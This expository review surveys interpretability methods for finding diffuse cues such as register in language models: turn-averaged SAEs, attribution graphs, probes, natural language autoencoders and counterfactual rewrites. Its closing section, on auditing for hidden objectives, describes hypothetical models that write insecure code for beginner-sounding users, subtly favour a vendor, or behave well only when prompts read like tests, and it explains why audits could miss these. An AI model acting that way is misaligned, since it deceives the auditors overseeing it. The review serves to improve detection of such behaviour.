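Researchers at the AI company Anthropic developed span-level SAEs to make long conversations easier to study. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) explains that even a short transcript can produce thousands of token-level feature activations, many of them "boring" ones about syntax or particular words. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) instead averages the activations over each *turn*, a single message from the user or the assistant.

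They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 3,584 activations per token in each layer, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of conversations. Their SAEs took a turn's average activation, x̄, as input and were trained with the ordinary reconstruction error, ‖x̄ − x̂‖². Each SAE had 32,768 features, about 128 of them active for each input. A turn of any length therefore has about 128 active features, while a token-level SAE has that many for every token.

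They also built a *nested SAE*, which uses half of its features to reconstruct the average and all of them to reconstruct each token:

loss = error on each token (all features) + α × error on the average (first half only)

α was 1 in the main experiments. Another design, the *decoupled SAE*, used one SAE for the average and a second for each token's difference from it. The table shows the squared error as a share of the total energy, so an SAE that always output zero would score 1.

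| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Token-level | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The token-level SAE reconstructs averages poorly, so researchers cannot get good turn-level features by feeding averages into an existing SAE. The nested SAE does nearly as well as each specialized SAE on that SAE's own task.

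An SAE may have a low reconstruction error and still lose register. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounts for about 99.9% of the variance in the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, because a few tokens have enormous activations. Their token-level SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance in the other directions. Averaging might not solve this problem, because a token with 1,000 times the usual strength still contributes five times the usual strength to a 200-token average. Delisle and Tan did not test turn-averaged SAEs, and Der and colleagues used a later layer of a related model, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

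### Coverage and discrimination

Der and colleagues tested how well the features described 2,000 turns that were not in the SAEs' training data. For the token-level and nested SAEs, they ranked features either by their highest strength at any token or by their total strength over the turn. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then judged the lists of feature labels in two main ways.

The judge's *discrimination* task was to pick which of ten texts a list described. Its *coverage* task was to compare two lists with a summary of the turn and choose the list that described the turn more completely. The summary had 24 fields, including topic, structure, tone and intent.

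| Features | Right text out of ten | Average share of coverage comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| Token-level, highest strength | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| Token-level, total strength | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| Nested, total strength | 70.6% | 31.5% |
| Nested, highest strength | 57.3% | 3.4% |

The rankings reverse because the two tests depend on different information. One rare word can be enough to pick the right text out of ten, while register narrows the choice much less. If half of all texts are casual, knowing that the right one is casual still leaves an average of 4.5 of the nine wrong ones. In the coverage test, a rare word helps with at most a few of the 24 fields, while broad features can fill in many. The discrimination score therefore doesn't show whether an SAE has found register.

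The 87.9% figure is an average over four opponents, including two nested lists that usually lost. Against the strongest token-level list, turn-averaged features won 79.7% of comparisons. Turn-level features also do not guarantee good coverage. The nested list ranked by total strength usually lost, even though about 99% of its features came from the half trained on averages. Der and colleagues compare this list to a turn-averaged SAE with half the capacity.

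The results depended heavily on the judge. When the researchers supplied the beginning of Sonnet's answer, a common way to control its format, turn-averaged features won only 49.1% of comparisons, about what chance would give. In the same checks, turn-averaged features won 83.1% without this step, and 62.7% or 82.7% with a smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers consider the 49.1% result a failure of the judge. Scoring the numerical similarity between labels and summaries, without a judge, also ranked turn-averaged features first, but only narrowly, at 0.663 against 0.647 for the better token-level list.

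Labelling may also account for some of the advantage. Claude labelled turn-averaged features after reading whole turns, but for token-level features it read texts with the strongest tokens marked. Such marks can make a broad feature look like a feature for one word. The judge saw only the labels, so it could not tell a narrow feature from a broad one with a narrow label. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

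### Style features in both kinds of SAE

The coverage test included register only as part of one field, which combined formality with vocabulary and sentence structure. The judge gave one verdict on all 24 fields together, so turn-averaged features could have won without describing register any better.

Der and colleagues also hand-picked examples from 316,000 turns. One turn compares a neuron's activity to a firework show. Its turn-averaged features included "Enthusiastic, engaging explanations of technical and factual topics", while the closest token-level feature was "Casual, energetic first-person character speech in quotes". The token-level SAE captured the style but not the fact that the text was explaining something technical.

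In an appendix, the researchers report a search for features connected with particular traits. They collected responses written under opposite instructions, such as to be theatrical or subdued, and ranked features by the ratio of their average strengths in the two sets. For the theatrical style, the top turn-averaged feature was "Archaic, flowery, or mock-medieval/biblical writing style", with a ratio of 398. The top token-level feature was "Archaic, flowery, verbose language tokens in stylized roleplay", with a similar ratio of 441.

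This result shows that token-level SAEs can contain features for a style, which counts against the strong form of the claim. However, the researchers named the style in advance and summed each feature's activations over the whole response. To avoid generic features, they also excluded any that were active in more than 20% of held-out data. Ordinary formality is much more common than mock-medieval prose, so this filter could remove a formality feature that an investigator needs.

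The closest SAE study of register appears to be *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), which examines informal language in Gemma 2 9B. It compares sentences that use the same word either as slang or literally, and reads token-level features only at that word. This helps separate informal meaning from spelling, but it treats register as located at a single word.

As with attribution methods, no one appears to have planted a register shortcut and tested whether a span-level SAE reveals it. Researchers could run this test with the formal and casual rewrites described earlier, giving an investigator the active features from both kinds of SAE without naming the cue. Finding a feature labelled "casual writing" would still not show that the model relied on register.

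### Tracing features across a conversation

*Attribution graphs* address reliance more directly by estimating how features affect each other and the output. In the turn-level version that Der and colleagues built, each node is a feature in one turn at one layer. The edge from feature A to feature B has the weight

W = (1/n) × Σₜ aₜ (d · gₜ)

Here n is the number of tokens in A's turn, aₜ is A's strength at token t, d is A's direction, and gₜ is the gradient of B's average input with respect to the activations at token t. The formula is gradient times input, applied inside the model. For a turn-averaged feature, aₜ is the same at every token.

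Turn-level graphs are much smaller than token-level graphs. For ten turns totaling 250 tokens, with four layers and 128 features per layer, a turn-level graph has about 5,000 nodes and a token-level graph has about 128,000.

In the main example, a 14-turn conversation, the model first refuses harmful requests, then complies, and finally produces repetitive nonsense. The researchers traced the nonsense back through a feature for jailbreak prompts, which try to override a model's safety rules, to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. When they built a similar graph from token-level features, it contained no feature for adversarial prompts and led instead to features such as "chemical compound names" and "JSON".

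This evidence comes from one conversation, and the researchers selected the path by hand from a graph that still had about 1,300 nodes after automatic pruning. The feature may also be missing only from that graph. The token-level SAE they used to study traits had several features for jailbroken personas, so token-level SAEs can represent jailbreaks, although that SAE came from a different layer and was trained only on the assistant's turns.

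A more systematic test used a 12-paragraph system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and eight questions, each meant to make one paragraph relevant. For example, a multiplication problem targeted the instruction to show working in maths. The researchers measured the intended paragraph's share of the system prompt's attribution and compared it with that paragraph's share for a neutral request.

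The intended paragraph's share rose for every question with turn-averaged, token-level and nested features, by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points. For the multiplication problem, it rose from 6.2% to 7.0% with turn-averaged features and from 5.2% to 5.9% with token-level ones, so turn averaging had no clear advantage. The comparison covers only the intended paragraph, so another paragraph's share could have risen more.

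One of the 12 paragraphs told the model to write in a formal, academic tone, but none of the eight questions targeted that instruction. This method would have trouble with it because formality should also affect the answer to the neutral request, so subtracting the neutral result would remove much of the effect. A poor baseline can make an attribution method miss a diffuse cue in the same way.

Finally, the researchers tested the edge weights by adding a small push along a feature's direction throughout a turn and measuring the change in the target feature. In 300 conversations, the weights predicted the direction of the change almost every time for all three designs. They predicted its relative size less well for turn-averaged features than for the other two. Turn-averaged graphs were the simplest to read but accounted for the least of the model's computation, while nested graphs accounted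 for the most.

### Reconstructing a passage or predicting its neighbour

An SAE trained to reconstruct the average of a passage's activations must still reproduce the effects of the passage's particular wording. This matters most for short passages. In the review example, averaging over 32 tokens reduces the token-specific energy to 70/32, or about 2.2, which is still more than register's energy of 1.

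Wang and colleagues tried two ways of training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on *chunks*, passages of 32 to 512 tokens. Let m_A and m_B be the average activations of two neighbouring chunks from the same document. The Mean-Chunk SAE encodes m_A and reconstructs it. The Cross-Chunk SAE encodes m_A to predict m_B, and m_B to predict m_A. The language model processes the chunks separately, so neither average contains information from the other chunk.

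Incidental wording in one chunk does not help predict the next, so Cross-Chunk's training does little to encourage features that represent it. A shared register does help, but so do a shared topic, author and layout, and the training does not separate these from register. Unlike the Temporal SAE, though, Cross-Chunk does not explicitly reward features for distinguishing one document from others, so it may be better suited to a register that many documents share.

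The researchers trained both on activations from Qwen3.5-9B, using a billion tokens of text. By the test described earlier, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk features were high-level, compared with 17.2% for a token-level SAE. A language model judged the features without knowing which SAE each came from. It worked from texts instead of existing labels, which avoids one weakness of the turn-averaged study. But "high-level" includes topics, intentions and styles, so these percentages do not show how many features concerned register.

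Wang and colleagues also tested whether features could detect kinds of reasoning without familiar cue words. One kind is *backtracking*, in which someone meets an obstacle and revises a plan. A text can describe this without the word "wait", and can use "wait" for other reasons. A language model wrote passages for five kinds of reasoning, and the researchers chose one feature from each SAE for each kind. They then tested these features on new passages and on two rewrites of each, one that kept the reasoning but removed the cue words and one that did the reverse.

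The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of the backtracking passages that had no cue words. The features from two token-level SAEs, an ordinary one and a Temporal SAE, each detected less than 5% of them.

The test was especially hard for the token-level SAEs, however, because the rewrites removed the words that their chosen features had responded to, while the other set deliberately kept them. Wang and colleagues argue that this is realistic, because real examples of reasoning may lack those words. The Temporal SAE detected the most reasoning in the original passages. When the researchers averaged the ordinary SAE's features over 128-token chunks and reset the threshold, its detection rate on the original backtracking passages fell by 31 percentage points, but its rate of correctly rejecting passages with only cue words rose by 24 points. Some of its sensitivity to single words therefore came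 from how they had scored it.

The advantage was also smaller across all five kinds of reasoning. The researchers scored each SAE by averaging the share of cue-free passages it detected and the share of cue-only passages it rejected. The ordinary token-level SAE scored 46.6% and the Temporal SAE 25.9%. Three versions of a Joint-Chunk SAE, which combines the two chunk-level targets, scored between 59.2% and 64.0%. A feature that never fired would score 50%, because it would reject every cue-only passage and detect no cue-free ones.

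Cross-Chunk did best at matching passages from the same document that shared few words. It ranked the correct passage in the top five of 749 in 77.0% of cases, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE. Token-level features had done best on the discrimination test for turns, where a distinctive word could identify the text. They did worse here because the matching passages had few words in common. The passages could still match in topic, style or format, and the result does not show which of these Cross-Chunk relied on.

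*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the opposite target. Its SAE encodes one step of a worked solution, and the decoder reconstructs the step's text with access to all the earlier steps, so the features need to contain only what the step adds. A probe predicted a step's length from these features with an average error of about 2, compared with 26 from combined token-level features, so the step-level features contain at least one statistic of the whole input. But a register that stayed the same from the first step would already be in the context, and encoding it again would do little to improve the reconstruction.

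### What averaging loses

Averaging over a turn hides brief signals because it shrinks them relative to steady ones. Suppose a secret trigger word has a strength of 10 at only one token in a 200-token turn. Its average strength is 10/200 = 0.05, and its energy (strength squared) falls from 100 to 0.0025. The trigger would need a strength of 200 at that token to match a steady register with a strength of 1.

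Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, observed this problem in probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One probe scored every token and averaged the scores. For a linear probe with weights w, this is the same as scoring the average activation:

(1/n) × Σₜ w·xₜ = w·x̄

The averaging probe missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts, but 99.13% when the attack was a small part of a very long prompt containing code. A probe that used the highest scores missed only 0.4% of attacks in long prompts, but it flagged 7.76% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the averaging probe. A probe that used the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens was a good compromise, missing 3.03% of attacks in long prompts and flagging 1.23% of harmless ones.

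A short window would bring out register less, because averaging over ten tokens reduces token-specific energy only tenfold. A researcher who doesn't know whether a cue is brief or steady therefore needs more than one window length, or both token-level and span-level features. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found no single best way to aggregate over tokens, even for related tasks. In texts about companies, the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, while the highest value over all tokens worked best for social and governance content.

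Averaging can also hide a property of the whole text if the model stores it at only a few tokens. Der and colleagues cite evidence that the activation at a full stop can summarize the preceding sentence. If a model records the register of a 200-token review only at its ten full stops, with an energy of 1 at each, the strength in the average is 10/200, so the energy is again only 0.0025. A token-level SAE would have a better chance of finding this cue, which is diffuse in the input but localized inside the model.

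*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared probes for sentiment in reviews that used the average activation with probes that used only the last token. Averaging raised the AUC by only 0.006 to 0.015 in three models, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. This suggests that the last token already contained most of the information about sentiment in the average. If the same is true of register, an investigator could look for it at the last token, though a token-level SAE would find it only if it were strong enough there relative to the other features.

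## Probes, verbal readouts and rewritten inputs

The main argument against pessimism about diffuse cues is that a cue spread over the whole input may be compact inside the model. A classifier that gives one rating to a 200-token review has to combine evidence from all 200 tokens, and in doing so it may compute a single quantity that measures how casual the text is. An investigator who found that quantity would not need to locate the cue in the text.

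The design of a classifier guarantees only part of this. With two classes, the last layer usually computes the answer from one direction in the activations, so everything that affects the answer is combined into one number. In the earlier review example, that number would be 5.0, which doesn't show that 4.0 came from register and 1.0 from the word "refund". For the reply to work, the model must also represent register separately at some earlier point.

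*A Universal Vibe?* provides some evidence that Gemma 2 9B does this for informal language. For English, Hebrew and Russian, the researchers listed the 100 SAE features whose firing rates rose most when a word was used as slang rather than literally. In a middle layer, ten features appeared on all three lists. When the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the lists never shared more than seven features. Steering the model with the shared features changed the formality of its output in all three languages and in six others.

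Even here, "compact" means a small group of features rather than one. Another 210 features were on only one of the three lists. One of the best individual features was right 96.6% of the time when it fired, but fired on only 24% of the slang tokens.

### One direction for a whole text

The simplest way to look for a compact representation is to collect texts with and without a property and subtract their average activations:

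v = average activation of casual texts − average activation of formal texts

The score of a new text is the dot product v · x̄, where x̄ is the text's average activation. Anything the two groups have in common cancels out, and the effect of random differences between texts shrinks as the groups grow. The cue doesn't need to be at a particular location, because every token contributes to the averages. It also doesn't need one of a limited number of feature slots, as it does in an SAE.

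Chen and colleagues applied this idea to character traits in 2025, under the name *persona vectors*. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses their recipe to find a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. The researchers prompted the model for altruistic and non-altruistic answers to the same questions, and had another model rate each answer's altruism from 0 to 100. They kept the pairs in which the first answer scored at least 50 and the second scored less. If S is the set of these pairs, and Pᵢ and Nᵢ are the average activations over the two answers in pair i, the vector is

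v = (1/|S|) × Σ (Pᵢ − Nᵢ)

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to study whole characters. They asked three open models to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost. For each role, they generated 1,200 responses and averaged the activations over all tokens in the responses that stayed in character. Although the activations have thousands of dimensions, 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among the resulting vectors.

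The most important direction ran from fantastical characters to roles that resemble an ordinary AI assistant, and the order of the roles along it was very similar in all three models (correlations above 0.92). When Lu and colleagues pushed a model's activations away from the assistant end, the model more readily took on another identity. Stronger pushes often produced a mystical, theatrical style. In Gemma 2 27B, the second direction seemed to run from informal roles, such as bartender and podcaster, to systematic ones, such as theorist.

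A character's manner runs through a whole response, so these results show that at least some diffuse properties have compact representations. They are weaker evidence about style alone, because a bard and a consultant differ in what they say as well as how they say it. Some diffuse cues also don't reduce to a single direction that researchers can find. TCAV, which also looks for a single direction, struggled with the planted blur described earlier.

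### What a probe reads and what the model uses

A probe or a difference of average activations can confirm a suspicion about register, but only after someone has formed that suspicion and collected examples. The examples may also differ in unintended ways.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found this problem in probes for *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Researchers usually train such probes to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' messages. Devbunova trained one on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, then tested it on users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options. The probe classified 94.5% of these rewritten messages as tests, but none of a set of conversational test prompts, because it had learned the layout of a benchmark.

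A second probe, trained on all four combinations of layout and purpose, misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and recognized all the conversational test prompts. But those prompts all came from one collection of dialogues, and the probe may have learned to recognize that collection, because balancing the examples removes only the differences the researcher has thought of.

Other studies use different safeguards. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair match in style, length and topic, but one suggests a test and the other suggests real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares its probes with simple classifiers that use only a prompt's length or its special tokens. If length alone works as well as the probe, the probe's success is weak evidence that it detects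 awareness.

Even if a probe reads the right property, the model may not use it, as in the last layers of the counting model described earlier. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes performed about equally well whether or not a model's task required the property they were reading. A small example shows one way that reading and using can come apart. Suppose a model has two activations:

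h₁ = register + topic
h₂ = topic

Casual and formal texts differ on average only in h₁, so the difference of averages points along (1, 0). But h₁ also depends on topic, so it is a poor measure of register if topic varies a lot. The best linear probe computes h₁ − h₂, using h₂ as a suppressor to cancel the topic, so its direction is (1, −1). Pushing the activations along this direction would raise h₁ but also lower h₂, changing the model's representation of the topic.

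*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports that, in three real models, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment differed from the one that best changed the model's behaviour in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property. The best steering directions were closer to the difference between the two classes' average activations. A weak effect from steering along a probe's direction is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores the property.

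Deleting the probe's direction can mislead in the same way. *Refit the Probe* (2026) deleted the direction a probe had found and trained a new probe on what remained. In one small model, the new probe was still 100% accurate because other directions contained the same information. The paper then repeated the deletion until no linear probe could beat chance. In two pretrained models, this removed 71% and 89% of task accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions removed less than 3%. Deleting only one direction had suggested that the models did not need the information. If a model can recover a diffuse cue from many parts of the input, it may well encode that cue in several directions too.

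### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. This method does not require anyone to name a property. It uses two models made from copies of the language model under study. The *verbalizer* receives one activation in place of a word's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* estimates the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training reduces the squared error between the estimate and the original activation, as in an SAE.

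The reconstructor is trained by gradient descent on this error. Word choice isn't differentiable, so the verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, which gives a higher reward to descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction.

The loss doesn't require the text to make sense to a person, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. The NLAs explained about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after this step, and 60% to 80% after the main training.

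The instructions for the summaries suggested kinds of feature to mention, including "Stylistic/register patterns". An NLA may therefore be unusually good at mentioning register, and less good at mentioning diffuse properties that were not on the list. A weak register direction could also be part of the 20% to 40% of the variance that is left unexplained, as it can with an SAE. But an NLA has no fixed dictionary and no limit on active features, and it can mention a casual tone in two words.

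In one case, an NLA helped explain what looks very much like reliance on a diffuse cue. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. For one message that it answered in Russian, the NLA's descriptions repeatedly referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The model still answered in Russian when "champagne" replaced "vodka". The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a non-native English speaker. The researchers then found training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language.

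A model trained on such data could learn to detect traces of translation throughout a message. That would be a diffuse cue, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not identify which features of the English the model was using. The NLA may also have been unnecessary. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave two older Claude models a description of the behaviour and asked for five possible causes. Claude Opus 4.1 named the faulty training data among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in six.

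Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested more directly whether NLAs reveal diffuse properties. They used blog posts by people of different ages, prose from different periods between 1700 and 1920, and English essays by native speakers of nine languages. After removing texts that gave away the answer, they asked Qwen3-8B to guess the writer's age, the period or the native language, either from the text itself or from an NLA's descriptions of Qwen3-8B's own activations at four to eight random positions. Qwen3-8B guessed better from the descriptions than from the text with almost all of the 32 wordings of the question.

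This is good evidence for the reply to pessimism, since a trait that runs through a whole text was readable at a handful of arbitrary tokens. However, a careful reader could also detect the traits, because Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone. The test also does not show that Qwen3-8B's ordinary output depends on these traits. After the early stages of training, the NLA's descriptions became less informative about historical period even as its reconstructions kept improving, perhaps because other details reduced the reconstruction error more.

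Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that between 76% and 93% of the claims in descriptions from four publicly released NLAs had no support in the source text or contradicted it. They used a language model to split the descriptions into separate claims and check each against the text. One NLA's description gave three different names, all wrong, for a performer whose real name appeared in the source sentence as Di'Jonn Grizzell. Yet a language model given only the descriptions correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about the source text's topic, sentiment, grammar or language.

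These error rates cover claims about the text. They do not measure how often NLAs are wrong about the model, because a correct claim about the model's expectations might also count as unsupported. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims became more common when they retrained NLAs on three open models. The two teams used different models and judges.

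The errors are less of a problem for register than for names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details, and that claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. A register that lasts for a whole text should produce the same claim at many tokens, whereas a secret trigger word may affect the descriptions at only one or two.

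Researchers have also reduced the errors. Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions more accurate by rewarding true claims during a short final stage of training. Rewarding true claims throughout training made the descriptions vague. Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task so that the NLA had to capture the range of activations that fit a description, not only their average. This lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims to between 61% and 73%.

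### Changing the style and keeping the content

To find out whether a model relies on register, an investigator can change the register and see what happens to the output. A *counterfactual rewrite* is a version of an input in which one property is different and the content is the same. With N texts, each in a casual and a formal version, the average effect of formality is

effect = (1/N) × Σ [f(formal versionᵢ) − f(casual versionᵢ)]

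Hofmann and colleagues used such pairs in their study of dialect. Pairing matters because content usually affects the output more than style does. Suppose a model gives one review 4 points for its content and another 0, and adds 1 point to any review written casually. The formal version of the first review scores 4 and the casual version of the second scores 1, so comparing them makes formality appear to raise the score by 3. Comparing the two versions of either review correctly shows that formality lowers the score by 1.

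A pair is only as good as the rewrite. Suppose the score is

score = 1 if the review is casual + 0.02 per word + 1.5 if it contains "great"

The original is a casual 50-word review that contains "great", so it scores 1 + 1 + 1.5 = 3.5. The table shows what an investigator would measure with different rewrites.

| Rewrite | Words | Contains "great" | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, otherwise the same | 50 | Yes | 2.5 | −1.0 |
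| Formal and longer | 100 | Yes | 3.5 | 0 |
| Formal, with "satisfactory" for "great" | 50 | No | 1.0 | −2.5 |
| Casual and longer | 100 | Yes | 4.5 | +1.0 |

Formal writing tends to be longer, so a language model asked for a formal version could easily produce the second rewrite. The investigator would then conclude that register doesn't affect the model being studied. The third rewrite makes the effect of register look two and a half times too large, because "satisfactory" is fainter praise as well as more formal.

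The last row changes the length but not the register, so subtracting it from the second row removes the effect of length and leaves the true effect of register, 0 − 1.0 = −1.0. This is exact only if the two effects add, which they may not in a real model. Another control is to rewrite a text into formal language, rewrite the result back into casual language, and compare the two rewrites, which both contain whatever traces the rewriting model leaves.

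Experimental controls cannot completely separate register from word choice, because contractions and slang are part of what makes a text casual. An investigator has to decide which words belong to the register and leave the rest unchanged.

Both kinds of mistake occur in practice. In Devbunova's study, the benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the users' messages 113, so she selected messages with matching lengths. She also found that the model used to rewrite messages as multiple-choice questions had included an answer in some of them without being asked. Removing these answers raised the share of rewrites that the probe classified as tests from 55–70% to 94–95%, so they had hidden part of the effect.

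*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) rewrites test questions in the style of real users' requests, partly by removing formatting and shortening them. If a model then behaves differently, the cause could be the style, the layout or the length. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used similar edits to test their NLA's descriptions of evaluation awareness. One edit turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message that began with "Hey" and described a compound the user had just made. Across eleven sets of test questions, signs of awareness in the NLA's descriptions were as common after the edits as before, or less common.

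*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that checks like these show that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But a state that responded only to the register of exam questions would pass them too. To tell these apart, researchers would need casual messages that are clearly tests and exam-style messages that clearly are not.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

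Researchers can also use rewritten inputs to grade other interpretability tools. A good explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. Karvonen and colleagues built a large test on this principle in August 2026, using behaviours that nobody had deliberately introduced.

An AI agent looked for unexpected behaviour in 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations. It then edited the prompt in various ways, collected 30 new responses to each version, and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in 1 of 30.

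The researchers turned such edits into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the rate changed by at least 50 points and false if it changed by at most 15, and dropped the cases in between. A language model then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It worked either unaided or with an NLA, an SAE, or an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about activations. The table gives the AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B.

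| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions considerably worse. The results were the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and when the researchers varied how much the predictor could use each tool.

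The tools' descriptions usually included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but almost never connected them. The NLA's descriptions gave the causal link for only three of 479 true claims. With the NLA, Claude Opus 4.8 became more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect, which lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%. As with probes, a description of what an activation contains does not show how the model uses it.

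The test probably includes few diffuse cues. In the examples that Karvonen and colleagues describe, the cause is typically a phrase, a name or a line of instructions. They also removed edits that changed several things at once and behaviours with only a vague statistical cause, and a change of register could fall into either group. Including these cases did not change the overall result, but they did not report results for style separately. A version of the test built from formal and casual rewrites would show whether tools that read activations have an advantage when no word in the conversation stands out as a likely cause.

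### Methods that propose the property

Rewriting requires an investigator to think of register before testing it, but some methods generate candidate cues automatically. StylEx, introduced by Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues in 2021, does this for images (unrelated to the StyLEx method for text mentioned earlier). They train an image generator to copy photographs so that a given classifier responds to each copy as it did to the original. The generator has many internal settings, which tend to control separate visual attributes. StylEx changes these settings one at a time, ranks them by their effect on the classifier, and shows people the same image before and after each change.

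A setting can in principle control a tint or texture across the whole image, so the cue does not need a location for this method to work. The method also tests reliance directly, because it changes the image and measures the output. But it can find only cues that the generator reproduces and that people can recognize in the pictures. A trace of file compression might meet neither condition. Livne and colleagues found that generators also leave their own fingerprints in an image's fine detail. A classifier that relies on fine detail may respond to those instead.

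For text, an investigator can sort inputs by the output of the model being studied and ask a language model how the high-scoring and low-scoring groups differ. Systems such as RadDiff do something similar with sets of X-rays. A language model can read only a limited number of examples closely, so it helps to have it propose descriptions from a small sample and then to check each description on a larger one.

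Suppose 70% of high-scoring reviews and 50% of low-scoring ones are casual. With 20 reviews in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 15 percentage points, so a test could easily miss a true difference of 20 points. With 500 in each group, the standard error is about 3 points. The larger sample should consist of new reviews, because about five of every 100 descriptions the language model proposes will pass a 5% significance test by luck.

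Descriptions found this way only identify correlations, so the language model may describe a topic that often occurs with the register instead of the register itself. Sorting different versions of the same reviews would avoid this problem, but the investigator would have to create those versions first.

The agent that Karvonen and colleagues built combines the two steps by proposing a cause, editing the prompt to test it, and using the result to choose the next edit. It typically runs 5 to 15 experiments at a total cost of one or two dollars. Such an agent could propose register as a cause and rewrite a whole prompt to test it, but its edits would need the same controls for length and wording as any other edits.

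Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model can usually guess roughly the right cause of an unexpected behaviour within 10 to 100 tries. If that holds for diffuse cues, an investigator could test every guess. It is more likely to hold for register, which has a name and which language models can change on request, than for a statistical trace that nobody has described.

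## What this means for detecting hidden objectives

Developers may audit a language model before release for a *hidden objective*, a goal or disposition that the model does not reveal when asked. Diffuseness could hide an objective in two ways. The trigger may be diffuse, as when a coding assistant writes insecure code only for users whose messages read like a beginner's. Or the behaviour itself may be diffuse, as when an assistant biased towards one cloud provider recommends it in 52% of answers, where an unbiased assistant would do so in 50%.

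### A diffuse condition or a diffuse expression

Suppose a model writes insecure code when a message reads like a beginner's. The condition is diffuse but the behaviour isn't, so one answer can be enough for an auditor to recognize it. Auditors are also likely to meet the condition by accident. If one in 20 ordinary messages reads like a beginner's, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one, but it would almost never include a secret password.

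Explaining the answer is harder. Attribution scores may be spread thinly over the whole message, and a token-level SAE may return only features for particular words. Rewriting the message in an expert's style and probing for expertise both still work, but the auditor must first suspect that the user's apparent expertise matters. A span-level SAE might give the auditor that idea.

Auditors will not find a hidden behaviour by accident if it appears only when the prompt does not look like a test. They write their prompts as tests, so all those prompts may look like tests.

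An auditor cannot detect a diffusely expressed objective by judging answers one at a time, since no single recommendation of a cloud provider is suspicious. The auditor has to count recommendations across many answers, which requires an unbiased model to compare with and a guess about what to count. Even with 5,000 answers from each model, the standard error of the difference is about 1 percentage point, so a true difference of 2 points would barely stand out. Averaging activations over many answers could in principle reveal the bias without guessing what to count, if the bias shifts the activations slightly in the same way each time.

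### Prompts that read like tests

A model that behaves well only when a prompt reads like a test would pass many audits. Neat formatting, invented names and an oddly complete description of the task can all suggest a test, so the model probably uses both diffuse and localized cues to detect one.

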